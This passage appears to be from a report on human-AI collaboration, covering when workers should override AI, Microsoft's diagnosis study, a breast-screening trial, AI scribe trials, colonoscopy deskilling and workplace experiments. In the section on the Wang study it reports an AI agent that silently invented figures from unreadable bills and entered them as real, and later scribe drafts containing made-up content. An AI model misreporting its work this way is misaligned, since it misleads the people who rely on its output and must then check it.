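| | Worker right | Worker wrong |
|---|---|---|
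| Software right | 73 | 12 |
| Software wrong | 7 | 8 |

They agree on 81 readings, and there the worker has nothing to override. On the other 19 the worker has to choose between the software's judgment and their own. Let p be the probability that the worker overrides the software on the 7 readings where it is wrong, and q the probability on the 12 where it is right. The number of correct decisions is then:

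score = 85 + 7p − 12q

The pair beats the software alone only if 7p exceeds 12q, which means the worker has to override the software more than about 1.7 times as often when it is wrong as when it is right.

- A worker who never overrides scores 85, the same as the software.
- A worker who always overrides scores 80, the same as working alone.
- With p at 0.6 and q at 0.4, the score is 84.4. The worker gains 4.4 from the software, but the home would do slightly better without the worker.
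- With p at 0.6 and q at 0.3, the score is 85.6, and there is a little synergy.
- A worker who always knows which of the two is right scores 92. No amount of skill at overriding can rescue the 8 readings that both get wrong.

Accepting the software's judgment on any of the 7 is overreliance, but accepting it on the 8 is not. Overriding it on the 12 is the opposite mistake, which researchers call underreliance.

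An augmentation gain is much easier to get than synergy. A worker who tossed a coin at every disagreement with the AI would score 82.5, compared with 80 alone. This helps explain why the meta-analysis found a large augmentation gain and negative synergy in the same experiments.

When p and q are equal, the worker overrides the software without any sense of when it is wrong, and the score always falls between the two solo scores. The hotel reviewers' 69 per cent is what people would get by overriding 22 per cent of disagreements at random, though they may have overridden more often and with some skill, which can produce the same score. A second experiment by the same researchers used the same design and an equally accurate AI to classify pictures of birds. People alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. Random overriding could not have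 raised the score above 81, so the participants must have had some idea of when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better judges of advice about it.

The score gives every error equal weight, but in a nursing home, missing a fall is worse than making a needless visit. If the home sent someone whenever either the software flagged a possible fall or the worker suspected one, it would make more needless visits but miss fewer falls, and residents could be safer even if the score went down.

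### Learning when to trust the AI

Developers often display an AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer to help people judge its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference and suggested that researchers move on to other questions.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and replied that most participants never had a chance to learn. In a typical study, people came for a single session, had no practice, worked through about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 studies had conditions that gave people the correct answer after each case. Without that feedback, participants who read the AI's explanations can't learn whether good explanations accompany good answers.

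The reanalysis, which the team revised in August 2026, found average synergy of +0.12 where people got feedback and −0.17 where they didn't, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider in studies where the AI gave explanations, with synergy averaging +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. When the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no detectable difference.

This is a plausible account of why explanations had looked useless, but the evidence is thin. The +0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so the ones that gave it may differ in other ways. When Berger and colleagues added each of the other study characteristics to the analysis in turn, the effect kept the same direction. They still call the results correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

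In three studies with data on individual cases, Berger and colleagues found that participants moved towards the AI's answers over time when the AI was better and they had useful signals to guide them. This is sensible, but in the arithmetic above it lowers p and q together, which brings the pair up to the software's 85 and no higher. To do better than the software, people must learn which of its answers are bad, and this is harder, especially if the bad ones are rare.

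Feedback at work is often worse than in a laboratory. A care worker who responds to an alert by visiting the resident finds out within a minute whether the visit was necessary, but one who dismisses the alert finds out only if something goes badly wrong, and perhaps not until morning. The home could improve this feedback by having a colleague check on the residents behind a few randomly chosen dismissed alerts each night and tell the worker what they found.

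### Who gives the first opinion

Another design choice is whether people see the AI's answer before or after forming their own view. Seeing it first seems likely to encourage overreliance, so doctors might do better if they commit to a diagnosis before consulting the AI.

At least one experiment points the other way. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes a study in which doctors gave a second opinion after seeing ChatGPT's initial diagnosis. These pairs did better than either doctors or ChatGPT alone. When the doctor went first and ChatGPT gave the second opinion, the pairs did worse than ChatGPT alone. Kahn doesn't name the study or report the size of the differences. In this account the two arrangements also differ in who decides last, so the advantage may come from that and have little to do with the order of reading.

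The same article describes an experiment by business professors at New York University and Emory University on advertisements for beauty products. Ads made entirely by AI raised click-through rates by 19 per cent. Ads that human experts made and AI then edited did worse than the experts' unedited work. The combination came last even though the meta-analysis found its gains in creation tasks like this one. The professors did not test people editing the AI's ads, so it remains possible that AI is better at drafting than at editing.

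Doctors don't always gain much from going second, though. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' summary for clinicians of an article in the medical journal JAMA, reports that GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while doctors using it reached 76 per cent. The doctors evidently didn't use many of the AI's better answers. The summary adds that reluctance to follow algorithms appears in 75 per cent of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. This casts some doubt on the idea that skilled people are better judges of advice. Experts may well catch more of the AI's mistakes, but if they also reject more of its correct answers, q rises along with p and the gain disappears.

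### Help with one step, or with the whole task

In the experiments so far, the person and the AI answered the same question. Most office work has many steps, and a worker can use AI for one or all of them.

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues hired 48 freelancers to do 16 realistic tasks, three people to a task, and recorded their screens and keystrokes. The tasks included checking attendance data, predicting stock prices and designing a logo. The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and they used AI in about a quarter of the recordings.

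Three-quarters of the AI users asked it for help with a single step, such as ideas for a design. They finished 24.3 per cent faster than people who worked without AI. The rest handed over the whole task, and they were 17.7 per cent slower. Their work had changed from making something to checking and repairing what the AI had made. Only 40 per cent of their workflow matched that of people working unaided, against 77 per cent for those who used AI for a step. (Two people who both worked without AI matched 84 per cent of the time.)

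The slowdown illustrates Bainbridge's complaint about giving people the job of checking well, but it rests on very few cases, since a quarter of 48 recordings is about 12 and a quarter of those is about 3. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues think that those who handed over everything tended to know less about the task. Such people might have been slow anyway, and they would take longer to find the AI's mistakes.

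The same paper tested agents working alone, and the results explain why checking took so long. The agents needed 88 per cent less time than people, but their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower. One agent that couldn't read a set of scanned bills made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. A reviewer can find an error like that only by going back to the bills, which is most of the original task.

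Wang and colleagues also tried splitting a task according to what each side did well. An agent had failed at a data analysis because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent produced a correct spreadsheet, and the analysis took 68.7 per cent less time than a person needed alone. This is a single demonstration, but unlike in nearly all the experiments in the meta-analysis, neither side redid the other's part.

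These agents dated from 2025 and ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Today's agents can often finish much longer tasks, so they probably leave less to repair. Delegating a whole task, which used to slow workers down, may now save them time. The gain from help with one step is less likely to have reversed, but it may be small compared with the time saved by delegating the whole task.

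### Microsoft's diagnosis experiment

The most prominent recent comparison of people and AI is Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system for diagnosing patients, which the journal Science published in October 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called it an important step towards "medical superintelligence".

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which a single language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests of little value, and one checks the others for consistency. They debate and then ask the patient a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis.

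The patients come from 304 difficult cases in the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case begins with a summary of two or three sentences. Another language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the file doesn't contain a requested result, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the case, because the researchers had noticed that people could tell from "not available" that they were on the wrong track. A panel of doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and concluded that none gave the diagnosis away. A further model marks the final answer and counts it as correct if the treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis.

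In the 2025 version, 21 American and British doctors solved 20 per cent of the cases, while MAI-DxO solved up to 85.5 per cent. The contest wasn't fair, because the doctors had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The Science version added doctors who could consult references. 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), a Korean news report, gives the results as 83 per cent for MAI-DxO, 36 per cent for doctors with textbooks and the internet, and 22 per cent for doctors without. On cases from American emergency admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and doctors 47 per cent.

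Much of this success comes from the underlying models. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with a simple prompt and no panel, solved 78.9 per cent of the difficult cases. The panel added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost of each diagnosis by about $3,000, from $8,400. It added about 15 points with GPT-5.5. It added almost nothing on the emergency cases.

None of the doctors in the comparison used MAI-DxO, so the study has no score for the two together and can't show an augmentation gain or synergy. The two solo scores do show how hard synergy would be to achieve. Suppose the doctors with references would solve 6 of the 17 cases in 100 that the system misses, the same 36 per cent that they solve overall. The system would then get 53 cases right that they get wrong, and the pair would beat the system only if 6p exceeded 53q. The doctors would have to override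 it about nine times as often when it was wrong as when it was right. That may be easier than it sounds, since a correct diagnosis is often easier to recognise than to think of, which would keep q low, but it would take an experiment to find out.

The gap also depends on who took part. The study compared the system with generalists working alone, but hospitals normally refer such cases to specialists or teams. The gatekeeper also reported physical examination results in writing, so that work was done before the AI or the doctors began. With a real patient, somebody has to notice a sign such as swelling and decide that it is worth mentioning.

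Microsoft's next study will involve real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They will receive their usual care, and those who agree will also talk to the AI. The researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) says the study will test how well the tool ranks emergency patients by urgency. As described, the study will again compare the AI with doctors who don't have it.

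An earlier study in *Science* this year has a similar limitation. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 outperformed doctors, including on real emergency cases. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release that described these as emergency-room decisions (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*). The task was to write a second opinion, not to manage a patient.

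### What survives as AI improves

In a JAMA article summarised by epocrates, the physician and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors say AI alone will probably soon provide better care than doctors, or than AI under doctors' control, at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They make an exception for radiology, the field of the mammography trials, because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there.

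Nearly all their evidence comes from written cases and simulations. They dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. This is reasonable given how fast AI has improved, but the comparison of 92 with 76 per cent also comes from an old model, GPT-4. Two of the four also have a financial interest, as one is chief executive of an AI clinic company and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

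Their general argument doesn't depend on those details, however, because the arithmetic supports it. Suppose the nursing home's software improves until it is wrong on only 5 readings in 100, while the worker is still wrong on 20 and both are wrong on 4. The worker can now correct the software on 1 reading and spoil a correct answer on 16. Even a worker who always caught the one mistake would have to override the software on fewer than 1 in 16 of those correct answers to do any good.

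Referring disagreements to a second care worker doesn't fix the design either. With the original software, the home would do better than the software alone if the second worker settled more than 63 per cent of the 19 disagreements correctly (12 ÷ 19). With the improved software, the second worker would have to settle more than 94 per cent of the 17 disagreements correctly.

Both results assume that the worker makes most of the same mistakes as the software, plus some others. This overlap matters as much as the error rates. If the worker and the improved software were both wrong on only 1 reading instead of 4, the worker could correct 4 of the software's 5 mistakes. A worker who overrides the software 90 per cent of the time when it is wrong and 10 per cent when it is right would then raise the score from 95 to 96.7. With the larger overlap, the same worker would lower it from 95 to 94.3.

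So a worker can still make a very good system more accurate by using information the system lacks. Better software will shrink that advantage where a sensor or a medical record could supply the missing information. The advantage will shrink more slowly where the information comes from dealing with people. In some tasks, people also care who is doing the work. In the advertising experiment, customers who learned that AI had made an ad were almost a third less likely to buy the product, an effect that did not show up in click-through rates.

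The other option that remains as AI improves is to divide the work, because then people don't have to second-guess software that judges better than they do. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone recommends redesigning the whole process around what people and AI each do better. Vaccaro says people were better at tasks that involved understanding context and emotions, while AI was better at repetitive, high-volume work. In the nursing home, the software could decide which room comes first, and the care worker could find out what is wrong when they get there.

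The two options can conflict. A care worker who has just sat with a resident may know that the resident is restless because her daughter didn't come, which no bed sensor records. If the home moves that worker to a screen to check the software's alerts, the worker loses the contact that made their overrides useful. An experiment could test this by giving half the care workers ten minutes with each resident before they see any alerts, then comparing how often each group overrides the software when it is wrong and when it is right.

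## Clinical trials: AI that reads scans and writes notes for doctors

Hardly any of the laboratory experiments split a task between the person and the AI in advance. A breast-screening trial in southern Sweden did so with real patients, and the researchers then waited two years to see which cancers the screening had missed. Trials in American clinics have tested software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note.

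### Sorting mammograms by risk

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. By one estimate the second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, at the cost of twice the reading, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the women who need a second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

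- After each scan, the hospital's image archive assigned the woman at random to AI-supported reading or to the usual two radiologists. Neither she nor the person who took the images knew which.
- In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored the scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. About a tenth of scans get each score.
- One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9. Two read those that scored 10, and the second could see what the first had decided.
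- The radiologists knew the score from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but they read the images without the marks first.
- The researchers told them to recall every woman in the riskiest 1 per cent for more tests, unless the alarm was obviously false.

The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. They tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds, so a rise would have been a serious reason not to drop the second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The last row of the table covers only the first 80,033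 women.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings per 1,000 women | 1,159 | 2,080 |

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is at worst slightly poorer than the old one. The researchers decided beforehand to accept up to 20 per cent more interval cancers, given the work saved. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that interval is just under 1.20, so the AI met the limit. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed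 cancer cases". There were fewer (82 against 93), but a difference of 11 could easily be chance.

The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031), but it came mostly from finding more cancers and only a little from missing fewer. Based on the percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, in groups of the same size. That is 76 more cancers found, compared with 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they were larger, and the programme is meant to catch them early. Some might never have harmed the woman, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish these cases. Lund University says the additional cancers were mostly small, invasive and not yet in the lymph nodes, which is somewhat reassuring.

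The trial also doesn't show which part of its design led to the extra cancers being found. Removing a reader can't increase detection, so the gain probably came from the scores, the marks or the instruction about the riskiest 1 per cent, which the trial introduced together. It also had no group in which AI read alone, so it can't be used to measure synergy.

### One radiologist assisted, the other replaced

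A radiologist decided on every scan in the trial, so the software assisted whoever read the scan. But it replaced the second reader for nine women in ten, which cut reading by 44 per cent. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes this sort of arrangement as the full or partial replacement of one of the two radiologists. Where clinics can't fill their posts, nobody has to lose a job.

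Contact among colleagues also changes. Radiologists in the trial could still take a doubtful scan to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together. But a second reader who sees the first reader's assessment also gives and gets a little feedback on each scan, and only about a tenth of scans in the trial had a second reader.

Beginners could lose more. The trial let only radiologists with over two years' experience read alone. If a clinic read all its scans under the same rule, beginners would read only those that scored 10. Earlier studies of the software found 87 to 90 per cent of screen-detected cancers in that group, so beginners would see plenty of cancers but few of the ordinary scans they need to learn what normal looks like.

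The results also depend on the readers' experience. All 16 radiologists worked in one unit, and 12 of them read at least 5,000 scans a year. A less practised person reading alone might miss more. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt AI-supported screening. She calls the bar for starting "rather low" because it mostly means connecting the software to existing systems. Finding enough experienced people to read alone may be harder than connecting the software.

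### Software that drafts the note

An *ambient scribe* records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and drafts the note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Similar software drafts night reports for care workers.

In a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes or neither for two months from November 2024. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that doctors using Nabla spent 9.5 per cent less time writing notes than doctors without a scribe (confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2). Those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7 per cent less, a difference that could be due to chance.

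Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5 per cent of visits and DAX in 33.5 per cent. If Nabla saved no time in the visits where they didn't use it, it must have cut writing time by about a third in the visits where they did (9.5 ÷ 0.295). As with the estimate for the care homes that bought robots because of a subsidy, this figure may not apply more widely, since doctors presumably used the scribe in the visits that suited it.

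Both groups with a scribe also reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload than the doctors without one. The DAX group improved slightly more than the Nabla group on these measures, although DAX saved hardly any time. Doctors may feel better because they don't have to type and remember while listening, or they may give more positive answers because they know they have a new tool, which no trial can hide from them.

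The University of Wisconsin ran a smaller trial with 66 doctors and other practitioners. According to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, the researchers randomly divided them into three waves of 22. Each wave started using a scribe called Abridge at a different time, so the people still waiting served as the comparison. Exhaustion fell, and UW Health puts the time saved at 30 minutes a day per person. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* gives 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes. The trial was small, and participants rated their own exhaustion and knew whether they had the scribe, so "indisputable", as UW Health's chief medical information officer, Joel Gordon, described the data, is too strong.

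Across all the studies, the time saving is uncertain. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, estimates the average effect of scribes on documentation time at −0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from −1.10 to 0.61. The average saving is small, and the interval includes both a large saving and an increase in documentation time.

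### Where the saved minutes went

The largest comparison, described in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, was not randomised. It covered five American institutions over more than two years and compared how habits changed among about 1,800 clinicians who took up a scribe and 6,770 who didn't. For every eight scheduled hours, the scribe users spent 16 minutes less on documentation, a fall of 10 per cent, and 13 minutes less in the record system overall. They also saw half a patient more per week, which brought in $167 a month per clinician. Their time in the record system outside working hours did not change significantly compared with the others.

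By these figures, a clinician with 40 scheduled hours a week would save about 67 minutes. If visits last 20 to 30 minutes, half an extra visit would take 10 to 15 minutes, less than a quarter of the saving. Recorded evening work didn't fall either. The rest of the time may have gone to conversation, phone calls or lunch, which the record system can't measure.

Clinicians who used the scribe in more than half their visits cut their documentation time three times as much, but only 32 per cent of users did so. The scribe may have suited those clinicians better than others, so a hospital that required everyone to use it that often should expect smaller savings. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, said savings this modest were unlikely to explain the whole fall in burnout that other studies had found. The UCLA results for DAX are consistent with this.

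*Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 Dutch family doctors about using an AI scribe. Observers also timed 535 consultations, over two days without the scribe and two days with it. Documentation took 43 seconds less per consultation with the scribe. One doctor used the time to deal with more complaints in the same appointment, and others did practice paperwork. Some doctors used to type while patients undressed for an examination, and now stood waiting.

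So far, scribes have not led clinics to see many more patients. But most of these studies lasted only months, and employers set the length of appointments. A hospital that pays for a scribe could shorten its appointments next year, just as the nursing home could shorten the care worker's shift.

### Eye contact, measured and reported

AI scribes are usually promoted as a way for doctors to look at patients instead of screens, and doctors who use them mostly agree that they help with this. UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection* reports on a survey of more than 250 clinicians in six health systems, who said it was easier to stay present with patients. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, family doctors described more eye contact and nodding, and one said that patients with mental health problems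 "feel they're more heard". These findings are based on clinicians' own accounts of how they behaved and how their patients felt.

In a Singapore study, observers with stopwatches timed eye contact in 169 consultations by nine clinicians, each of whom worked one clinic session with an AI scribe and one without (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*). Eye contact took up 77.1 per cent of the consultation with the scribe and 69.6 per cent without, and it rose for eight of the nine clinicians. Consultations with the scribe were also slightly, though not significantly, shorter, so eye contact per patient rose only from roughly 8.0 to 8.4 minutes.

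The clinicians were experienced users of the scribe, they chose which sessions to have observed, and they knew they were being timed. Any of these could have enlarged the difference. Of 39 patients who answered a survey, 27 agreed that their doctor had focused on them more. But the researchers surveyed only patients whose visit had used the scribe, so it is unclear how many would have said something similar after an ordinary visit.

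The Dutch study surveyed patients in both periods and found no difference in how they rated communication or their relationship with the practice. Most patients noticed no change, and most didn't notice the scribe. The doctors said this was because nearly all of them barely typed during consultations anyway. A scribe can only free the attention that typing used to take. In Singapore, clinicians looked away from the patient for about 30 per cent of the visit, so a scribe had more room to help. The same may be true of many American clinics, but patients' ratings there haven't clearly shown a benefit. In one medical group, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no change in patient satisfaction, and a rise in "provider listened to me" scores among heavy users could have been chance.

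A recording device can also make conversation worse. One Dutch doctor made less small talk because the summaries became less accurate when the conversation wandered. Van Linschoten and colleagues interviewed doctors and patients, most of whom thought a scribe might discourage people from talking about domestic violence, addiction or mental illness. Most of the patients said it hadn't held them back, but patients who had kept quiet about such a problem might not tell an interviewer either.

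The best available test would be to compare patients' ratings of doctors randomly assigned a scribe with ratings of doctors who weren't. The UCLA team has the data, and its registered plan, *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (ISRCTN, 2026), is to use surveys that patients fill in after visits. These cover whether the doctor explained things clearly, listened, showed respect and spent enough time. Survey collection ended in July 2025, but the registry entry, last edited in February 2026, has no results.

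### Errors in the drafts

At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used a scribe for two months in 2024 and checked 356 of its drafts for errors. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, give the results:

- 18 per cent of drafts left out something the doctor would have included.
- 11.5 per cent contained something the AI had made up.
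- 9.3 per cent put in something from the conversation that didn't belong or came from the wrong speaker.
- 5.3 per cent had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Another said the patient had diabetes.

Among the notes for which the vendor had data, the doctors left 14.9 per cent unedited. If those notes were as likely as the rest to contain a serious error, about 8 notes in 1,000, or some 60 of the pilot's 7,545, would have gone into the record with one. The true number could be lower, because the doctors probably left the better notes unedited, or higher, because a doctor who corrects a few words can still miss a serious error.

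Error rates per sentence look much lower. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a count of 12,999 sentences, of which 1.47 per cent were invented, and 44 per cent of the invented sentences mattered clinically. If invented sentences were scattered evenly, a 20-sentence note would still have about a one in four chance of containing at least one.

Checking a draft note is easier than most of the checking Bainbridge complained about, because the doctor was in the room and knows what the patient said. But memory of the visit fades during the day, and doctors at Davis typically assessed a draft about four hours after the visit. The scribes in these studies mostly date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. That should make the notes safer, but it also makes it more tempting to sign them without reading, which is how overreliance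 starts.

Checking the notes also limits how much time an AI scribe can save. Some American doctors already worked with human scribes, and for them the AI replaces a colleague. According to the review of emergency medicine, a pilot in one emergency department compared 284 visits that used a human scribe with 426 that used an AI scribe. For adult patients, doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes with the AI and 1.8 with the human scribe, and they wrote more of the text themselves when using the AI.

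One of the Dutch doctors raised a different worry, that summarising the visit was part of working out what was wrong with the patient. If so, a scribe removes some of the doctor's thinking as well as the typing. The study's notes provide slight evidence of this. Notes written with the scribe recorded a fifth fewer symptoms, although their treatment plan sections were 57 per cent longer.

### Whether doctors lose the skill

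The best-known evidence of deskilling among doctors comes from colonoscopy. The doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. When the rate is higher, fewer patients develop bowel cancer later. AI systems help by highlighting possible growths on the screen.

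Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021, after which doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. According to the summary in Zhou (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so any loss was probably in the less dangerous growths.

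The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Zhou points out that it didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find, and that the patients differed between the two periods. However, the later group had more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas. That difference should have raised the rate, so it makes the result look stronger.

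In a published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have been shifting their effort to other tasks. If AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can concentrate on examining every fold of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. In response to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

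They also suggested that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. In many trials the same doctors may work both with and without AI, and if using it makes their unaided work worse, the difference between the two groups will look larger. A meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials, cited by Zhou, found adenoma detection rates of 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without. A deskilling effect of 6 points in the control groups would account for most of that 8-point difference. Zhou thinks the idea is hard to support without examining the design of each trial.

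The same doubt applies to MASAI. Before each session the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so the same 16 people read for both groups. If working with AI had made them worse at reading without it, the standard group's results would have been worse than they otherwise would have been. Nobody has shown that this happened. The radiologists also had plenty of practice without help, since about 70 per cent of scans in the AI group carried no marks and they first read the others with the marks hidden.

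The main follow-up on colonoscopy is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

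| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it but made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Neither group performed significantly worse after having AI than before. The confidence intervals for both groups exclude a fall in the odds of detection as large as the Polish one.

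The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they worked without it, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might wear off once the AI is gone. Even so, doctors at a hospital that keeps its AI could perform worse during a system failure. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths under 5 millimetres, which a doctor who has become less attentive might miss most. And the less experienced doctors were about a year and a half further into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

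A long-term study in Japan also found that doctors kept up their detection without AI. *Reply to Henry and East* reports no evidence of deskilling but urges caution, because the study didn't assign patients at random and the doctors used AI throughout.

Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Van de Sande and colleagues, among others, suggest regular practice with the AI switched off. Other correspondents want this especially for trainees, who may never build the skill, a concern that surgeons share. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found a growth in 8 more patients out of every 100 with the AI than they had before it, so each day of practice on real patients without it would probably leave a few growths behind. Simulators would avoid that but take some of the doctor's time.

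## Field and team experiments: output and communication among colleagues

The clinical trials measured doctors' time with patients but revealed little about how doctors deal with each other. Experiments in offices and call centres have looked more closely at how colleagues do so. They also raise the question of whether a tool that assists its user helps colleagues work together or stands in for one of them. In the nursing home, software that turns the night shift's notes into a summary for the day shift helps a team. Software that tells a newcomer how to calm a frightened resident may stand in for the experienced colleague the newcomer would otherwise have asked.

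Four large experiments provide most of the evidence. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed customer-support staff at a software company as they began to use an AI tool that suggests replies. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) compared people at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) who developed product ideas alone and in pairs, with and without AI. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) was an online experiment that gave each participant either a human or an AI partner. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's office assistant at 66 large firms.

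| Study | Participants | AI | Duration | Funder or backer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support staff | A tool based on GPT-3 | Rollout mainly in autumn 2020 and winter 2021 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 791 P&G staff | GPT-4 | One day each, May to July 2024 | Harvard Business School, in part |
| Ju and Aral | 2,234 people recruited online | GPT-4o | 40 minutes each, October 2024 | MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy |
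| Dillon and colleagues | 7,137 office workers | Microsoft 365 Copilot in its first year | Six months each, September 2023 to October 2024 | Microsoft, which sells the product |

All the AI used in these experiments is now well out of date. This matters most for whether AI can stand in for a colleague, since a better model would probably do so better.

### How a tool passes on know-how

The software company serves small American businesses, and most of its support staff work in the Philippines, answering technical questions by text chat. A chat takes about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what is wrong. The best staff ask more questions before they suggest a fix, so they waste less time on the wrong problem. Newcomers take months to learn to do this well, and by industry estimates 60 per cent of contact-centre workers leave every year.

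The tool's supplier started with GPT-3 and trained it further on past chats, using records of how long each one took and whether it solved the problem. Chats by top performers counted for more. During a live chat, the tool shows the worker suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the customer can't see. The worker can use, edit or ignore them. On average, staff followed 38 per cent of the suggestions. The tool passes on skills that are hard to put into rules, such as when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer. A newcomer who accepts a suggestion asks what an experienced colleague would have asked, and then sees how the customer reacts.

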